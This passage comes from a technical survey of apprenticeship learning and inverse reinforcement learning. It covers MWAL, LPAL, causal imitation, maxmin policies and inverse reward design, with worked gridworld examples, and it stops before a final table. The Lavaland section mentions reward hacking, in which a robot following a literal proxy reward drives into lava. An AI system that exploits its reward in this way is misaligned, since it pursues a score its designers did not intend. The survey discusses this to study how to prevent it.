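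Zahavy and colleagues also added "away steps", which reduce the probability of policies from earlier rounds that now make the mixture worse, such as waiting at the start. The number of rounds then grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε². The actual speed depends on the shape of the set, which they could not bound from the MDP's properties. Away steps converged faster in both of their tests, a 5-by-5 grid and a driving simulator.

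### Raising the weights where the learner trails

Syed and Schapire wanted a learner that could beat a bad expert. In MWAL, the adversary's weights come from their reward set with known signs. All k weights start equal. In each of T rounds, the algorithm solves the MDP for the current weights, compares the resulting policy with the expert feature by feature, and updates:

new weight of feature i ∝ old weight × β^(learner's total − expert's total), with β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T))

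Since β is below 1, features on which the learner trails the expert gain weight, and those on which it leads lose weight. After the last round, the algorithm returns a mixture that follows each round's policy with probability 1/T.

With three features and T = 2, β is 0.488. In round 1 all the weights are 1/3. The straight route scores −0.03, the route over red −0.05 and waiting 0, so the robot waits. It does worse than the expert on the dock feature, so that feature's weight rises. In round 2 the straight route scores 0.35 and the route over red 0.08, so the robot takes the straight route.

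| | Dock | Gravel avoidance | Red avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in round 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Lead over the expert (waiting) | −0.656 | 1.629 | 0 |
| Weights in round 2 | 0.550 | 0.107 | 0.343 |
| Lead over the expert (straight route) | 0.154 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Weights after round 2 | 0.548 | 0.070 | 0.382 |

Two rounds are too few, because the returned mixture makes the robot wait forever on half its runs. The trace uses the update as Syed and colleagues restated it in 2008, which makes the changes between rounds easy to see. The 2007 version multiplies each lead by (1 − γ)/4, which makes the exponent 40 times smaller when γ = 0.9. With that version and 100 rounds, the robot waits in the first 14 rounds and takes the straight route in the other 86. The mixture then leads the expert by 0.04 on the dock and 0.86 on gravel avoidance, and ties on red.

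The general proof combines two facts. First, each round's policy is the best one for that round's weights, so its margin under those weights is at least the game value, v*. Second, by a result from online learning, the study of repeated decisions against changing losses, the adversary does almost as well over T rounds with multiplicative weights as it would have done by using the single worst list of weights throughout. The difference is at most on the order of √(log k)/((1 − γ)√T), so the mixture's worst-case margin can fall below v* by no more than this amount.

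### Why the game value is at least zero

A guarantee of v* would be worthless if v* could be very negative. The previous section argued that it can't be, because the learner could copy the expert. But MWAL only mixes deterministic policies that look at the current state, and a human expert may randomise or rely on memory. Syed and Schapire's proof covers such experts too:

1. By the minimax theorem, the adversary can choose its weights first without changing the value: v* = min over w of max over π of [w · μ(π) − w · μE].
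2. Fix any w. The problem is now an ordinary MDP with a known reward, and every such MDP has an optimal policy that is deterministic. The expert can't beat it, so the maximum is at least 0.
3. This holds for every w, including the one that minimises the expression, so v* ≥ 0.

The second step assumes that the expert had no information or actions that the learner lacks.

A designer who doesn't know a feature's sign usually adds the feature's negative to the list. If the learner's total on the original feature differs from the expert's by d, the difference on the negated copy is −d, and one of the two is always zero or less. The adversary can put all its weight on that one, so no policy can guarantee a positive margin, and v* is 0. If the designer adds the negative of every feature, the worst-case margin is minus the largest absolute difference. This margin reaches 0 only when every total equals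 the expert's, so MWAL then mimics the expert, as the projection algorithm does.

Negating even one feature brings v* down to 0, although the learner can still outperform the expert on the others. v* is also 0 without any negation when the expert is perfect on some feature. In the robot's game, for example, the wasteful expert never touches red. No policy can do better on that feature, so v* is 0 even though the straight route is plainly better than the expert's.

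### What the guarantee asks for

Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

learner's return ≥ expert's return + v* − ε

as long as the number of rounds T and the number of demonstrations m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

m ≥ (2 / (ε′(1 − γ))²) × ln(2k/δ)

ε′ is one third of what remains of ε after subtracting the errors from approximate planning, truncated demonstrations and rewards that are not quite linear.

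With 3 features, γ = 0.9, ε′ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the value of (ε′(1 − γ))² is 0.0001, and the theorem requires about 49,000 rounds and 96,000 demonstrations. If there are no other errors, ε is 0.3, on a scale where returns run from −10 to 10. Halving ε′ quadruples both the rounds and the demonstrations. Both grow much more slowly with the number of features. With 300 features, the theorem requires about 257,000 rounds and 188,000 demonstrations.

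These numbers are sufficient, but smaller ones can be enough. The formula for T has to cover every game with k features, including ones in which the best policy changes constantly, but in the robot's game 100 rounds were enough for the mixture to match or beat the expert on every feature. The formula for m allows for demonstrations that vary as much as the features permit. The wasteful expert, though, does the same thing every time in an environment without chance events, so a single demonstration gives its exact totals.

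The formulas are also a poor guide for choosing between algorithms. Syed and Schapire say MWAL requires fewer demonstrations than the projection algorithm, although they believe their analysis would also apply to that algorithm. But for the same final ε of 0.3 and 3 features, the projection theorem requires only about 32,000 demonstrations. MWAL's formula gives the smaller number only when there are more than nine features.

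### How much the driving results owe to known signs

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL on a simulated three-lane highway. The collision feature was 0 on contact with another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature was 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature was 1/2, 3/4 or 1. One expert drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

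| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL with no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the learner maximised its own worst-case return, which MWAL does if one sets the expert's totals to zero.

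With the bad expert, the whole improvement comes from the signs, which are the designer's statement that collisions and grass are bad. The projection algorithm had the same demonstrations and reproduced the crashes, while MWAL kept the car on the road and got the same three figures as it did with no demonstrations.

Comparing the learner with a reckless expert can make it more reckless than it would have been without one. The car never crashed when it had no expert, but it crashed once every two seconds with the fast expert. If it had slowed down, it would have scored worse than the expert on speed, and the adversary could then have put all its weight on speed.

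The no-expert result depends on how MWAL sets its weights as well as on the signs. Medium speed is only one of several best policies for the worst-case reward, although Syed and Schapire call it the best. With γ = 0.9, a car that avoids both hazards has a total of 5 on each of them and at least 5 on speed, so its worst-case return is 5 at slow or medium speed. MWAL selects medium speed because its weights never reach zero, so speed always affects the choice.

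### One linear programme

The algorithms so far return mixtures of policies, which are awkward to describe and check. Syed and colleagues showed how to turn any mixture into a stationary policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. They average the occupancy measures of the policies in the mixture, and in each state the new policy chooses actions with probability proportional to their averaged occupancies.

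For example, the two-round MWAL robot waits forever on half its runs and takes the straight route on the other half. Waiting forever contributes 10 discounted steps of waiting at the start, and the straight route contributes 1 step of leaving it. Averaging reduces these to 5 and 0.5, so the converted robot leaves the start with probability 0.5/5.5 = 1/11 at each step. Its feature totals are unchanged, but it now eventually reaches the dock on every run.

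Occupancies also make the rounds unnecessary. Write x(s, a) for the occupancy of action a in state s, φᵢ(s, a) for feature i, α(s) for the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a) for the probability of moving from s′ to s. LPAL solves a single linear programme for x and one extra number, B:

maximise B

subject to

- B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s, a) x(s, a) − μE(i), summing over s and a, for every feature i
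- Σ x(s, a) over a = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a) P(s | s′, a) over s′ and a, for every state s
- x(s, a) ≥ 0 for every s and a

The first line of constraints requires the learner to exceed the expert by at least B on every feature. The second, the Bellman flow constraint, requires the discounted visits to a state to equal the chance of starting there plus the discounted arrivals. Any x that meets these constraints is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy, which takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) divided by the sum of x(s, ·). The largest possible B is the game value.

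Syed and colleagues timed the algorithms on grid worlds with one feature per region, stopping each algorithm when it reached 95% of the expert's return. Times are in seconds on an ordinary 2008 desktop computer, and the MWAL column gives times for the variant that solves each MDP by policy iteration.

| Grid | Features | MWAL | LPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 | 64 | 5.78 | 1.46 |
| 48 × 48 | 64 | 35.3 | 8.62 |
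| 48 × 48 | 2,304 | 1,402 | 11.1 |
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1,470 | 589 |

LPAL was always faster, but by a large margin only when there were many features, because MWAL must evaluate every feature in every round. A third variant solved a linear programme in each round of MWAL to return a stationary policy. It took over eight hours on the largest grid.

The experts in those tests were optimal. When Syed and colleagues went back to the driving simulator with experts that were each perfect on one feature and mediocre on the other two, LPAL did worse than MWAL. They drew 10,000 random lists of true weights and averaged the returns:

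| Expert | Expert's return | LPAL | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids collisions | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

(Random weights that sum to one would give an average of at most 6.67 with these features, so the test must have used another scale. The ranking is the useful part.)

Syed and colleagues attribute the difference to ties between optimal solutions, which also occur in the robot's game. The wasteful expert is perfect on red, so the largest possible B is 0, and any policy that does at least as well as the expert on every feature is optimal. Both the straight route and the expert's wasteful route qualify, so the solver may return either. MWAL avoids the wasteful route because it gives every feature some weight in every round. The two algorithms have the same theoretical guarantee, but it covers only the worst case and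 so doesn't reflect this difference. Syed and colleagues recommend LPAL for large problems or when people need to read the policy, and MWAL when they suspect that the expert is far from optimal. Brown and colleagues later used a modified LPAL as a baseline.

### Learning while acting

MWAL and the projection algorithm solve a complete MDP in every round, and all three algorithms need a model of the environment. Syed and Schapire sketched a way to learn without being given one. The learner estimates the effects of the actions that the expert took often and treats every other action as leading to a dead state, so it has no reason to try actions the expert rarely took.

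Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, let the learner practise in the real environment instead. After each episode, their algorithm makes one small improvement to the policy and one small change to the reward. They measure the learner's total shortfall from the expert over all K practice episodes, under the worst allowed reward. Divided by K, their bound on the average shortfall per episode is of the order of

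√(H⁴S²A/K) + √(H³SA/N)

for episodes of H steps, S states, A actions and N demonstrations. Practice shrinks the first term but has no effect on the second, so with few demonstrations the learner may stay some distance behind the expert however long it trains.

The bound relies on a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, even though the learner is supposed to follow an expert. Shani and colleagues tested the bonus on a small MDP with 400 random seeds, and the total shortfall was consistently lower with it. They argue that when demonstrations are scarce, the learner has to explore to find out what its actions do, even in states that the expert might reach. On a physical robot, though, exploring means taking actions that no expert has demonstrated, and a bound on average performance doesn't rule out one of them causing an accident. Shani and colleagues also ran a version with neural-network policies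 on simulated robots, where linear rewards did almost as well as neural-network rewards, so the linear form that the older algorithms need may be less limiting than it seems.

Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, fit these iterative algorithms into a common scheme. A convex MDP asks for the policy whose occupancy measure minimises some convex function, such as its distance from the expert's. One can solve it as a game in which one player sets the rewards and the other the policy:

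| Algorithm | Change to the reward in each round | Change to the policy in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | Switch to the worst reward for the mixture so far | Solve the MDP |
| MWAL | Take a small step | Solve the MDP |
| Online apprenticeship learning | Take a small step | Make one small improvement |

GAIL, an adversarial method with neural networks, also belongs to this family. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some convex goals, no single reward makes exactly the right policies optimal. This is why the algorithms average over rounds, and why the robot in the first section lost its guarantee when it optimised the final reward. Their summary describes MWAL as minimising the largest absolute gap to the expert, which is true only if the designer negates every feature. It also says that the max-margin variant of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which recomputes all the mixing weights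 in each round, converged faster than the projection version. It cites Abbeel and Ng for this, but they reported similar rates, with projection slightly ahead.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the same reduction applies when the aim is to recover a reward. If each player's total regret over K rounds grows like √K, the optimisation error shrinks like 1/√K. The paper cites a 2025 result that achieves √K regret for the policy player in MDPs with linear structure, which can have too many states to list in a table.

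### When the expert saw more than the learner

The proof that v* is at least zero fails if the expert acted on information that the learner doesn't have. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a system that learns to drive from drone footage. The car in front brakes half the time. The human driver sees its tail light, which the footage doesn't show, and holds back when the car brakes and accelerates when it doesn't. The driver therefore always keeps a good distance, which scores 1.

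In the footage, a score of 1 follows whether the driver accelerates or holds back. An ordinary IRL method concludes that the action makes no difference and that every policy matches the expert. But a car that always accelerates scores only 0.5, and so does any other policy that can't see the light. The computed margin is 0 and the real one is −0.5. More footage of the same kind would not reveal the error. (In Bareinboim and colleagues' formulas the signs are reversed, so a negative value means that the learner is ahead.)

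The tail light is an unobserved confounder, a hidden cause that affects both the expert's action and the outcome. The designer draws a causal diagram showing which variables influence each other and where hidden common causes may exist. The algorithm then searches for a set of observed inputs that blocks every path by which a hidden cause could link an action to the outcome, and removes inputs from this set until no more can be removed. The demonstrations are then enough to work out how any policy that uses only the remaining inputs would perform, even if the expert never followed it. The game is now the same as before, and Causal MWAL solves it with the ordinary weight updates.

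Removing inputs matters because an extra input can make the learned policy worse. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes an ant-like robot in a maze. The expert knows which way the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The compass reading correlates with the expert's turns in the demonstrations, so an ordinary learner comes to rely on it and steers into walls when the wind changes. The causal method leaves the compass out of its inputs.

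For the drone footage, no set of recorded inputs is good enough. The diagram can only reveal this problem, and the designer must then record the tail lights or find other data. If the designer leaves a hidden cause out of the diagram, it will go unnoticed.

The first causal methods also had trouble with long tasks. Tagor and colleagues report success rates as a share of the expert's:

| | Medium ant maze | Large ant maze | Medium humanoid maze |
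|---|---|---|---|
| Causal behaviour cloning | 88.9% | 71.2% | 30.8% |
| Causal GAIL | 84.6% | 13.1% | 0% |

Successful runs take about 300 steps in the first maze, 700 in the second and over 1,000 in the third. With the cloned policies, small errors accumulated until the robot left the states the expert had covered. Causal GAIL rarely completed the longer mazes during training, so it got little feedback about their later parts. The two new methods that Tagor and colleagues propose reached 90% of the expert's success rate on average, while methods that ignored confounding almost always failed. Both new methods choose their inputs from a short window of recent steps, which is correct only if hidden influences fade within a bounded time and the causal structure stays the same throughout. One of them, Causal SQIL, replaces the adversary with a fixed reward of 1 for the expert's steps and 0 for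 the learner's own.

*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the case where the expert sees only some of the hidden causes. Its method uses the earlier history of each run to separate the expert's deliberate choices from the effects of hidden noise. The designer must know how long the noise persists, or an upper limit on that time.

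## Computing a cautious policy for an environment the expert never saw

The projection algorithm, MWAL and LPAL all compare the learner with the expert's feature totals, so their guarantees hold only if the learner works in the expert's environment. A robot that learns in one building and works in another has no such benchmark. But if the same features describe both buildings, the demonstrations still give information about the reward. Huang and colleagues use the demonstrations only to decide which rewards remain possible, then maximise the learner's own return in the new environment under the worst of those rewards. As the two-route example showed, the resulting policy can deliberately leave the expert's route.

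Write W for the set of weights between −1 and 1 under which the expert came within ε of the best return in the old environment, and μ′(π) for the totals that a policy collects in the new one. The problem is then

max over π of min over w in W of w · μ′(π)

If the expert made the detour before tile E turned red, the detour shows that gravel is bad, but not how bad, and shows nothing about red. With the dock weight fixed at 1, the adversary can set both hazard weights to −1, so the route over gravel earns −0.09 and the route over red earns −0.154. Every mixture of the two routes also earns a negative reward, so the robot stays at the start. If the designer had limited the two hazard weights to between −0.5 and 0.5, the route over gravel would earn at least 0.36 and the robot would take it.

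An expert who had gone straight over the gravel would have been more useful here. If that expert lost at most 0.1, the gravel weight would be at least −0.282, and the route over gravel would earn at least 0.556 even with the wider limits. An expert who avoids a feature shows only that its weight is low, which the adversary would assume anyway.

### Testing one reward at a time

W has one constraint for every policy, far too many to write down. Huang and colleagues get round this with a separation oracle, a procedure that takes a candidate point and either accepts it as a member of the set or returns an inequality that every member satisfies and the candidate violates. For a candidate list of weights w′, it works like this:

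1. Solve the old environment's MDP for w′, which gives a best policy with totals μ(w′).
2. If w′ · μ(w′) is at most w′ · μE + ε, accept w′.
3. Otherwise reject it and return the inequality w · μE ≥ w · μ(w′) − ε.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the candidate has a dock weight of 1 and a gravel weight of −0.1. The straight route earns 0.72 under these weights and the expert's detour earns 0.656. The shortfall of 0.064 exceeds ε, so the oracle rejects the candidate. With the dock weight at 1, the inequality it returns requires a gravel weight of at most −0.115, so this one rejection rules out every higher gravel weight. With several experts, each in a different environment, the designer runs one such test per expert and keeps the weights that pass them all.

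### The exact solution

The maxmin problem is a linear programme: maximise z such that z ≤ w · μ for every w in W, where μ must be the totals of some policy in the new environment. It has infinitely many constraints, but the ellipsoid method needs only an oracle that checks whether a point satisfies them all and, if not, returns an inequality that the point violates and every feasible point satisfies. The method keeps an ellipsoid that is certain to contain the solution and applies the oracle to its centre. If the oracle returns an inequality, the method discards the part of the ellipsoid that violates it and draws a smaller ellipsoid around the rest. The number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

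The method also needs an oracle for μ, to check whether any policy could produce a proposed list of totals. Grötschel, Lovász and Schrijver proved in 1981 that anyone who can optimise every linear function over a convex set can also build a separation oracle for it, and Huang and colleagues use this result to get the oracle for μ. Optimising a linear function of the totals means solving an MDP with those weights, so an ordinary MDP solver is enough for both oracles. The solution is a list of totals, so the method still has to find a policy that produces them. The oracle has already solved the MDP for many sets of weights while checking totals, and some mixture of the resulting policies produces exactly the totals in the solution. A small linear programme finds the mixture's probabilities.

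The maxmin policy can therefore be computed in polynomial time, but the method is slow because the outer ellipsoid method runs a second ellipsoid method each time it checks a μ. If the environment is small enough for its states to fit in a table, linear programming duality would also turn the whole problem into a single linear programme of moderate size, much like LPAL. The oracles are more useful when the designer has a solver but no such table.

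### A faster approximation

MWAL avoids large programmes by playing the game in rounds, but it keeps one number for each corner of the reward set. Its own set has only k corners, one per feature. W can have exponentially many, so Huang and colleagues use another algorithm from online learning, follow-the-perturbed-leader. In each round:

1. Add up the weights that the adversary chose in earlier rounds, add random noise to each entry, and solve the new environment's MDP for the result. This gives the round's policy.
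2. Add up the feature totals of the earlier policies, add random noise, and find the list of weights in W that gives the sum its lowest score.

After T rounds, the learner follows each round's policy with probability 1/T. Without the noise, a small change in the running sum could make a player jump from one extreme choice to another, and an opponent could exploit these jumps. The noise makes the jumps less predictable.

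With probability at least 1 − 2ξ, the mixture's worst-case return falls short of the true maxmin value by at most

k² (6 + 4√(ln(1/ξ))) / √T

With 5 features and ξ = 0.05, the numerator is 323, so the theorem guarantees a gap of at most about 0.32 after a million rounds. The proof assumes that every feature total is at most 1, which in general requires multiplying the totals by 1 − γ. If exactly one terrain feature applies in each state, returns on this scale run from −1 to 1, and 0.32 is 16% of the range. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.01 would take about a billion rounds. Huang and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds in their main test, for which the bound is 4.6. That is more than twice the range, so the theorem guarantees nothing for that test.

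In practice the algorithm seems to converge much sooner. On a 50 by 50 grid with 25 features, it appeared to do so after 325 rounds, which took 55 minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. The adversary's step takes most of the computation because each oracle query requires solving another MDP. For this step, the experiments used a cutting-plane method that is faster in practice than the ellipsoid method. Apparent convergence doesn't establish that the policy is close to the maxmin policy, and Huang and colleagues report no comparison with the exact solution.

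They also extend the theorem to solvers that are only approximately optimal. An approximate solver can underestimate the best return, so the oracle may accept a reward under which the expert falls short of that return by slightly more than ε. If the solver's error is at most η, multiplying the accepted weights by ε/(ε + η) brings them back into W. This only helps if ε is positive, and it requires a known bound on the solver's error, which most deep reinforcement learning methods don't provide.

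### A fifth terrain and a second expert

In the gridworld test, the expert acted optimally on a 10 by 10 grid with a goal worth 10 and four terrains with rewards of −0.5, −0.2, −0.4 and −0.1. The learner then had to cross a 50 by 50 grid where 20% of the cells had a fifth terrain that the expert had never encountered. With ε at 0.5, the maxmin policy avoided the fifth terrain completely and favoured the same known terrains as the expert. When moves went in a random direction 10% of the time, the policy kept further away from the fifth terrain but occasionally stepped on it.

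The baseline was a policy with the correct rewards for the four known terrains and a random reward between −1 and 0 for the fifth. It often crossed the fifth terrain, as expected, because half of these random rewards were no worse than the reward for the worst known terrain. A stronger test would have included a planner that simply sets the fifth reward to −1. Huang and colleagues tested only maps on which the goal stayed reachable for every reward in W, so the results couldn't show whether caution would ever keep the robot at the start. They measured how much of each path lay on each terrain, but not what the robot gave up by avoiding the fifth.

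The experiment included no apprenticeship learning method. Huang and colleagues considered a direct comparison impossible because these methods require the training and test environments to be the same. The guarantees do require this, but MWAL itself needs only the expert's totals and a model of the environment where the learner will act. It could have run on the larger grid without its guarantee, and the results would have shown how much the missing guarantee matters.

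The other test used CartPole, a standard control task in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright, and added two zones with unknown rewards. Expert A had learned with only the left zone present, which gave a reward of −2 per step, and expert B with only the right zone, which gave +2. With A's demonstrations alone, the maxmin policy kept the cart in a narrow range just right of the centre and avoided both zones. With demonstrations from both experts, it used a wider range that extended into the right zone, because B's behaviour had ruled out the rewards under which that zone was harmful. The result is encouraging, but the theorem does not cover it because the solver was Q-learning, a trial-and-error method with no guarantee of finding an optimal policy.

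### When the evidence is a reward that somebody wrote

Designers often write a reward by hand with particular situations in mind, and this reward, like a demonstration, is evidence about the one they intend. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, so her reward for lava is arbitrary, and a robot that optimizes this reward as written may drive through it.

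They treat the written reward, called the proxy, as evidence about the true one. Their assumption is that a designer tends to choose a proxy that leads to good behaviour in the training environment. If w̃ is the proxy, w the true weights and φ̃ the average feature totals of a robot that follows the proxy in training, then

P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃)

where a larger β means a more competent designer. Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior over true rewards:

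P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ̃) over all the proxies the designer could have written. Without Z(w), the posterior would favour rewards that give every behaviour a high score.

Suppose a designer writes a reward for the original building that sends the robot on the detour. For simplicity, assume there are only two possible proxies, one for each route, and β is 10. If the true gravel weight is −0.5, the straight route earns 0.36 and the detour 0.656, so the designer picks the detour proxy with probability 0.95. If gravel is harmless, that probability is 0.18. With even prior odds, the posterior probability that the weight is −0.5 is 84%. The weight on red tiles doesn't affect any of these numbers, because no route in the original building crosses one, so its posterior equals its prior even if the designer explicitly wrote a 0 for red.

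Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One samples a limited number of proxies. The other replaces the proxy with β imaginary demonstrations that have totals φ̃ and applies maximum-entropy IRL to them. With either approximation, they draw reward samples from the posterior and plan against the worst sample.

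"Inverse Reward Design" tested this in Lavaland, a family of grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one pair of tests, the robot could recognise terrain types directly. The first added lava, which the proxy reward ignored. The second gave the robot two sensors that always agreed in training, but in the test, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took the proxy literally headed for the lava if the proxy relied on the wrong sensor. This is a simple case of reward hacking, where a robot collects reward in a way the designer didn't intend. The inverse reward design robot hit lava much less often in both tests and preferred targets on which the sensors agreed.

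In two harder tests, the robot saw each cell only as 50 numbers, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The method still worked well when the designer fitted a linear reward directly to these numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, because the inference relied on these labels and the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target. The literal robot also did worse in this test. All the tests used linear rewards, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that the method can't be expected to work if no reward in the prior is close to the true one. For example, a robot that sees terrain only as red, green and blue values probably can't represent the right reward as a weighted sum of them.

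*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) also treats the proxy reward as fallible but does not use a posterior. It maximises return under the worst true reward consistent with the proxy, and gives a formula for that reward. In its experiments, the resulting policies had better worst-case performance than those trained with ORPO, an earlier method that keeps a policy's occupancies close to those of a trusted policy.

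### What the worst sample is compared with

The choice of zero matters here, as it did for the own-return standard. If the designer subtracts one action's features from those of every action, that action scores 0 under every sample, and a worst-case planner picks it unless another action scores higher than 0 under every sample. The posterior doesn't change, because Z(w) cancels the shift.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore subtract a reference value for each sampled reward, and they compare three choices. These correspond roughly to the three standards of comparison for worst-case policies:

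| Reference value | Closest standard | What the robot does when very uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of the initial state | Own return, with staying put worth 0 | Stays where it is |
| Return of the proxy's behaviour in training | Margin over the expert | Tries to reproduce its training behaviour |
| Log of the sum of exp(return) over all trajectories | Regret, since the largest return dominates the sum | Picks a trajectory that compares well with the others under every sample |

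The second choice worked best. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, since the test maps usually had a path much like the training path. They expect the best choice to depend on the situation. In a building with a very different layout, training behaviour would be a poor fallback.

### One worst reward per policy, per run or per step

Huang and colleagues object that inverse reward design chooses the worst reward separately for each step or trajectory, "maybe too pessimistically", while they choose one for the whole policy. A small example makes it possible to check this. Let the dock be worth 1.5, without discounting, and suppose that either gravel costs 1 per tile and red is free, or the reverse. The robot can take a path with one tile of each kind, flip a coin between a path with two gravel tiles and a path with two red ones, or wait. Its worst-case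 scores are:

| Plan | One reward per policy | One per run | One per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gravel tile and one red tile | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Coin flip between two gravel and two red tiles | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The objection holds for the per-step version. The mixed path earns exactly 0.5 under either reward, but the per-step adversary penalizes gravel on one tile and red on the next, even though neither reward penalizes both. The robot therefore waits and gives up a guaranteed gain.

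The per-run version is harder to criticise. Under either reward, the coin flip earns 1.5 on half the runs and −0.5 on the other half. A designer should accept that if they care about the average, but not if they must avoid any bad run. Choosing a reward per run is the same as choosing one per policy if neither the policy nor the environment involves chance, because every run is then the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest solving the per-run version with the linear programme of Syed and colleagues, but that programme uses average totals, so it effectively chooses one reward per policy.

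Even so, the per-step version was substantially more robust when they compared planners before the main tests. They think this is because they had a limited number of samples. Suppose three terrains are new, and each sample has an independent 10% chance of making any one of them very bad. With 50 samples, there is a 98% chance that each terrain is very bad in at least one sample, which is enough for the per-step adversary. There is only a 5% chance that a single sample makes all three very bad. The per-step choice partly makes up for having few samples, but it ignores the posterior's information about trade-offs between features.

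Huang and colleagues' method doesn't have this problem because W, which isn't a list of samples, contains the reward that sets all the unseen terrains to −1 at once. A per-step adversary would change nothing on those terrains, so their gridworld test wouldn't have shown much difference between the two approaches. The approaches differ on features that the expert did encounter, where the demonstrations limit the combinations of weights.

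Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove a general version of this point. If a planner takes the worst reward separately in each state, as standard dynamic programming does, it solves the problem for a larger reward set, in which the rewards of different states vary independently. They propose instead a set that contains every reward within a total distance α of a known one. The worst reward then has an explicit formula. For ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the worst-case return is

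return under the known reward − α × length of the occupancy vector

The penalty is larger when a policy concentrates its visits on a few state–action pairs, so a cautious policy spreads them out. Gadot and colleagues trained policies with both kinds of set and tested them on 1,000 random rewards whose errors were correlated across states. Policies trained with the single overall limit had a higher average return over the worst 5% of rewards, and that return depended less on the choice of α. The method starts from a known reward and a chosen α, so a designer with only demonstrations would first have to obtain both.

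### When the new environment works differently

A learned reward can fail even when the terrain is the same if actions have different effects, because potential shaping is only harmless in the environment where it was calculated. In the earlier shaping example, stepping onto gravel brought a bonus of 0.9 and stepping off it brought a penalty of 1. Written as a reward for state–action pairs, this gives the bonus for moving right from the start. If a closed door now separates the start from the gravel, moving right leaves the robot at the start, where it collects the 0.9 again at every step and never receives the penalty. Pushing the door forever earns 9 and the detour only 0.656, yet the demonstrations in the original building fit this reward and the plain one equally well.

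"Minimax" or "worst case" in a recent paper's title or abstract sometimes, but not always, means protection against a wrong reward. Lazzati and Metelli use the idea in this sense, maximising performance under the worst reward that fits the feedback. Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, applies it to judging which of two given policies is better, a narrower task than planning.

The same two researchers moved away from the worst case later that year. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, point out that the largest regret over all rewards that fit a perfect expert is infinite for every policy, so the designer has to bound the set, and it isn't clear what bias this introduces. They plan instead with the average reward over a bounded part of the set. Drawing rewards uniformly from a cube makes some policies optimal for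 a larger share of the rewards than others, which amounts to an assumption about the expert. They therefore choose the bounded set so that, in the environment where the expert acted, every deterministic policy is optimal for an equal share of the rewards.

For a perfect expert, the rescaled average reward in states the expert visited is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for the others. In all other states, it is one divided by the number of actions. The learner therefore tries to repeat the expert's actions where it can. In the simulations, the new grid reversed the four arrow actions, but the learner still earned reward for choosing the same arrow in the same cell, even though that arrow now moved it the opposite way. The method assumes that the reward for each state and action stays the same, so it can't represent a tile that has turned red. It is less cautious than the worst-case methods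 and has only been tried on small grids.

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) uses "minimax" to mean an estimation technique. One player proposes value functions, and the other looks for where they violate the equations that correct values must satisfy. Neither player chooses a reward. The designer settles the ambiguity about the reward beforehand with a convention that fixes the average reward in each state under a chosen policy. If that convention is wrong, the robot may still push the door.

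The usual procedure estimates the reward and then plans with it, so errors in the estimate pass directly into the plan. Hao and colleagues improve the statistics by solving both problems together, which cancels the leading effect of one source of error, the mistakes in the equations for the original environment. Tests in a sepsis treatment simulator agreed with this analysis. Their guarantees also require the original data to cover the states and actions that matter in the new environment, so they don't apply to terrain that nobody has seen.

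A designer who can still collect demonstrations can also shrink the set of possible rewards before deployment. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and Wu (2026) select feedback from several environments for the learner. With the same amount of feedback, this gave much lower regret in held-out environments than uniform selection did.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where the expert demonstrates next. It picks the environment that would reveal the most about parts of the reward that are still uncertain. Their "min-max" loss is the expert's shortfall under a candidate reward, much like the quantity that Huang and colleagues compare with ε, but here the learner keeps only the reward that minimises it. Their worst case is over environments.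 After 100 demonstrations from a set of 10 environments, they measured the largest loss over 1,000 unseen ones. The table gives the losses multiplied by 100, for training sets whose environments all differed from each other to a similar degree and for sets in which some were much more distinctive than others:

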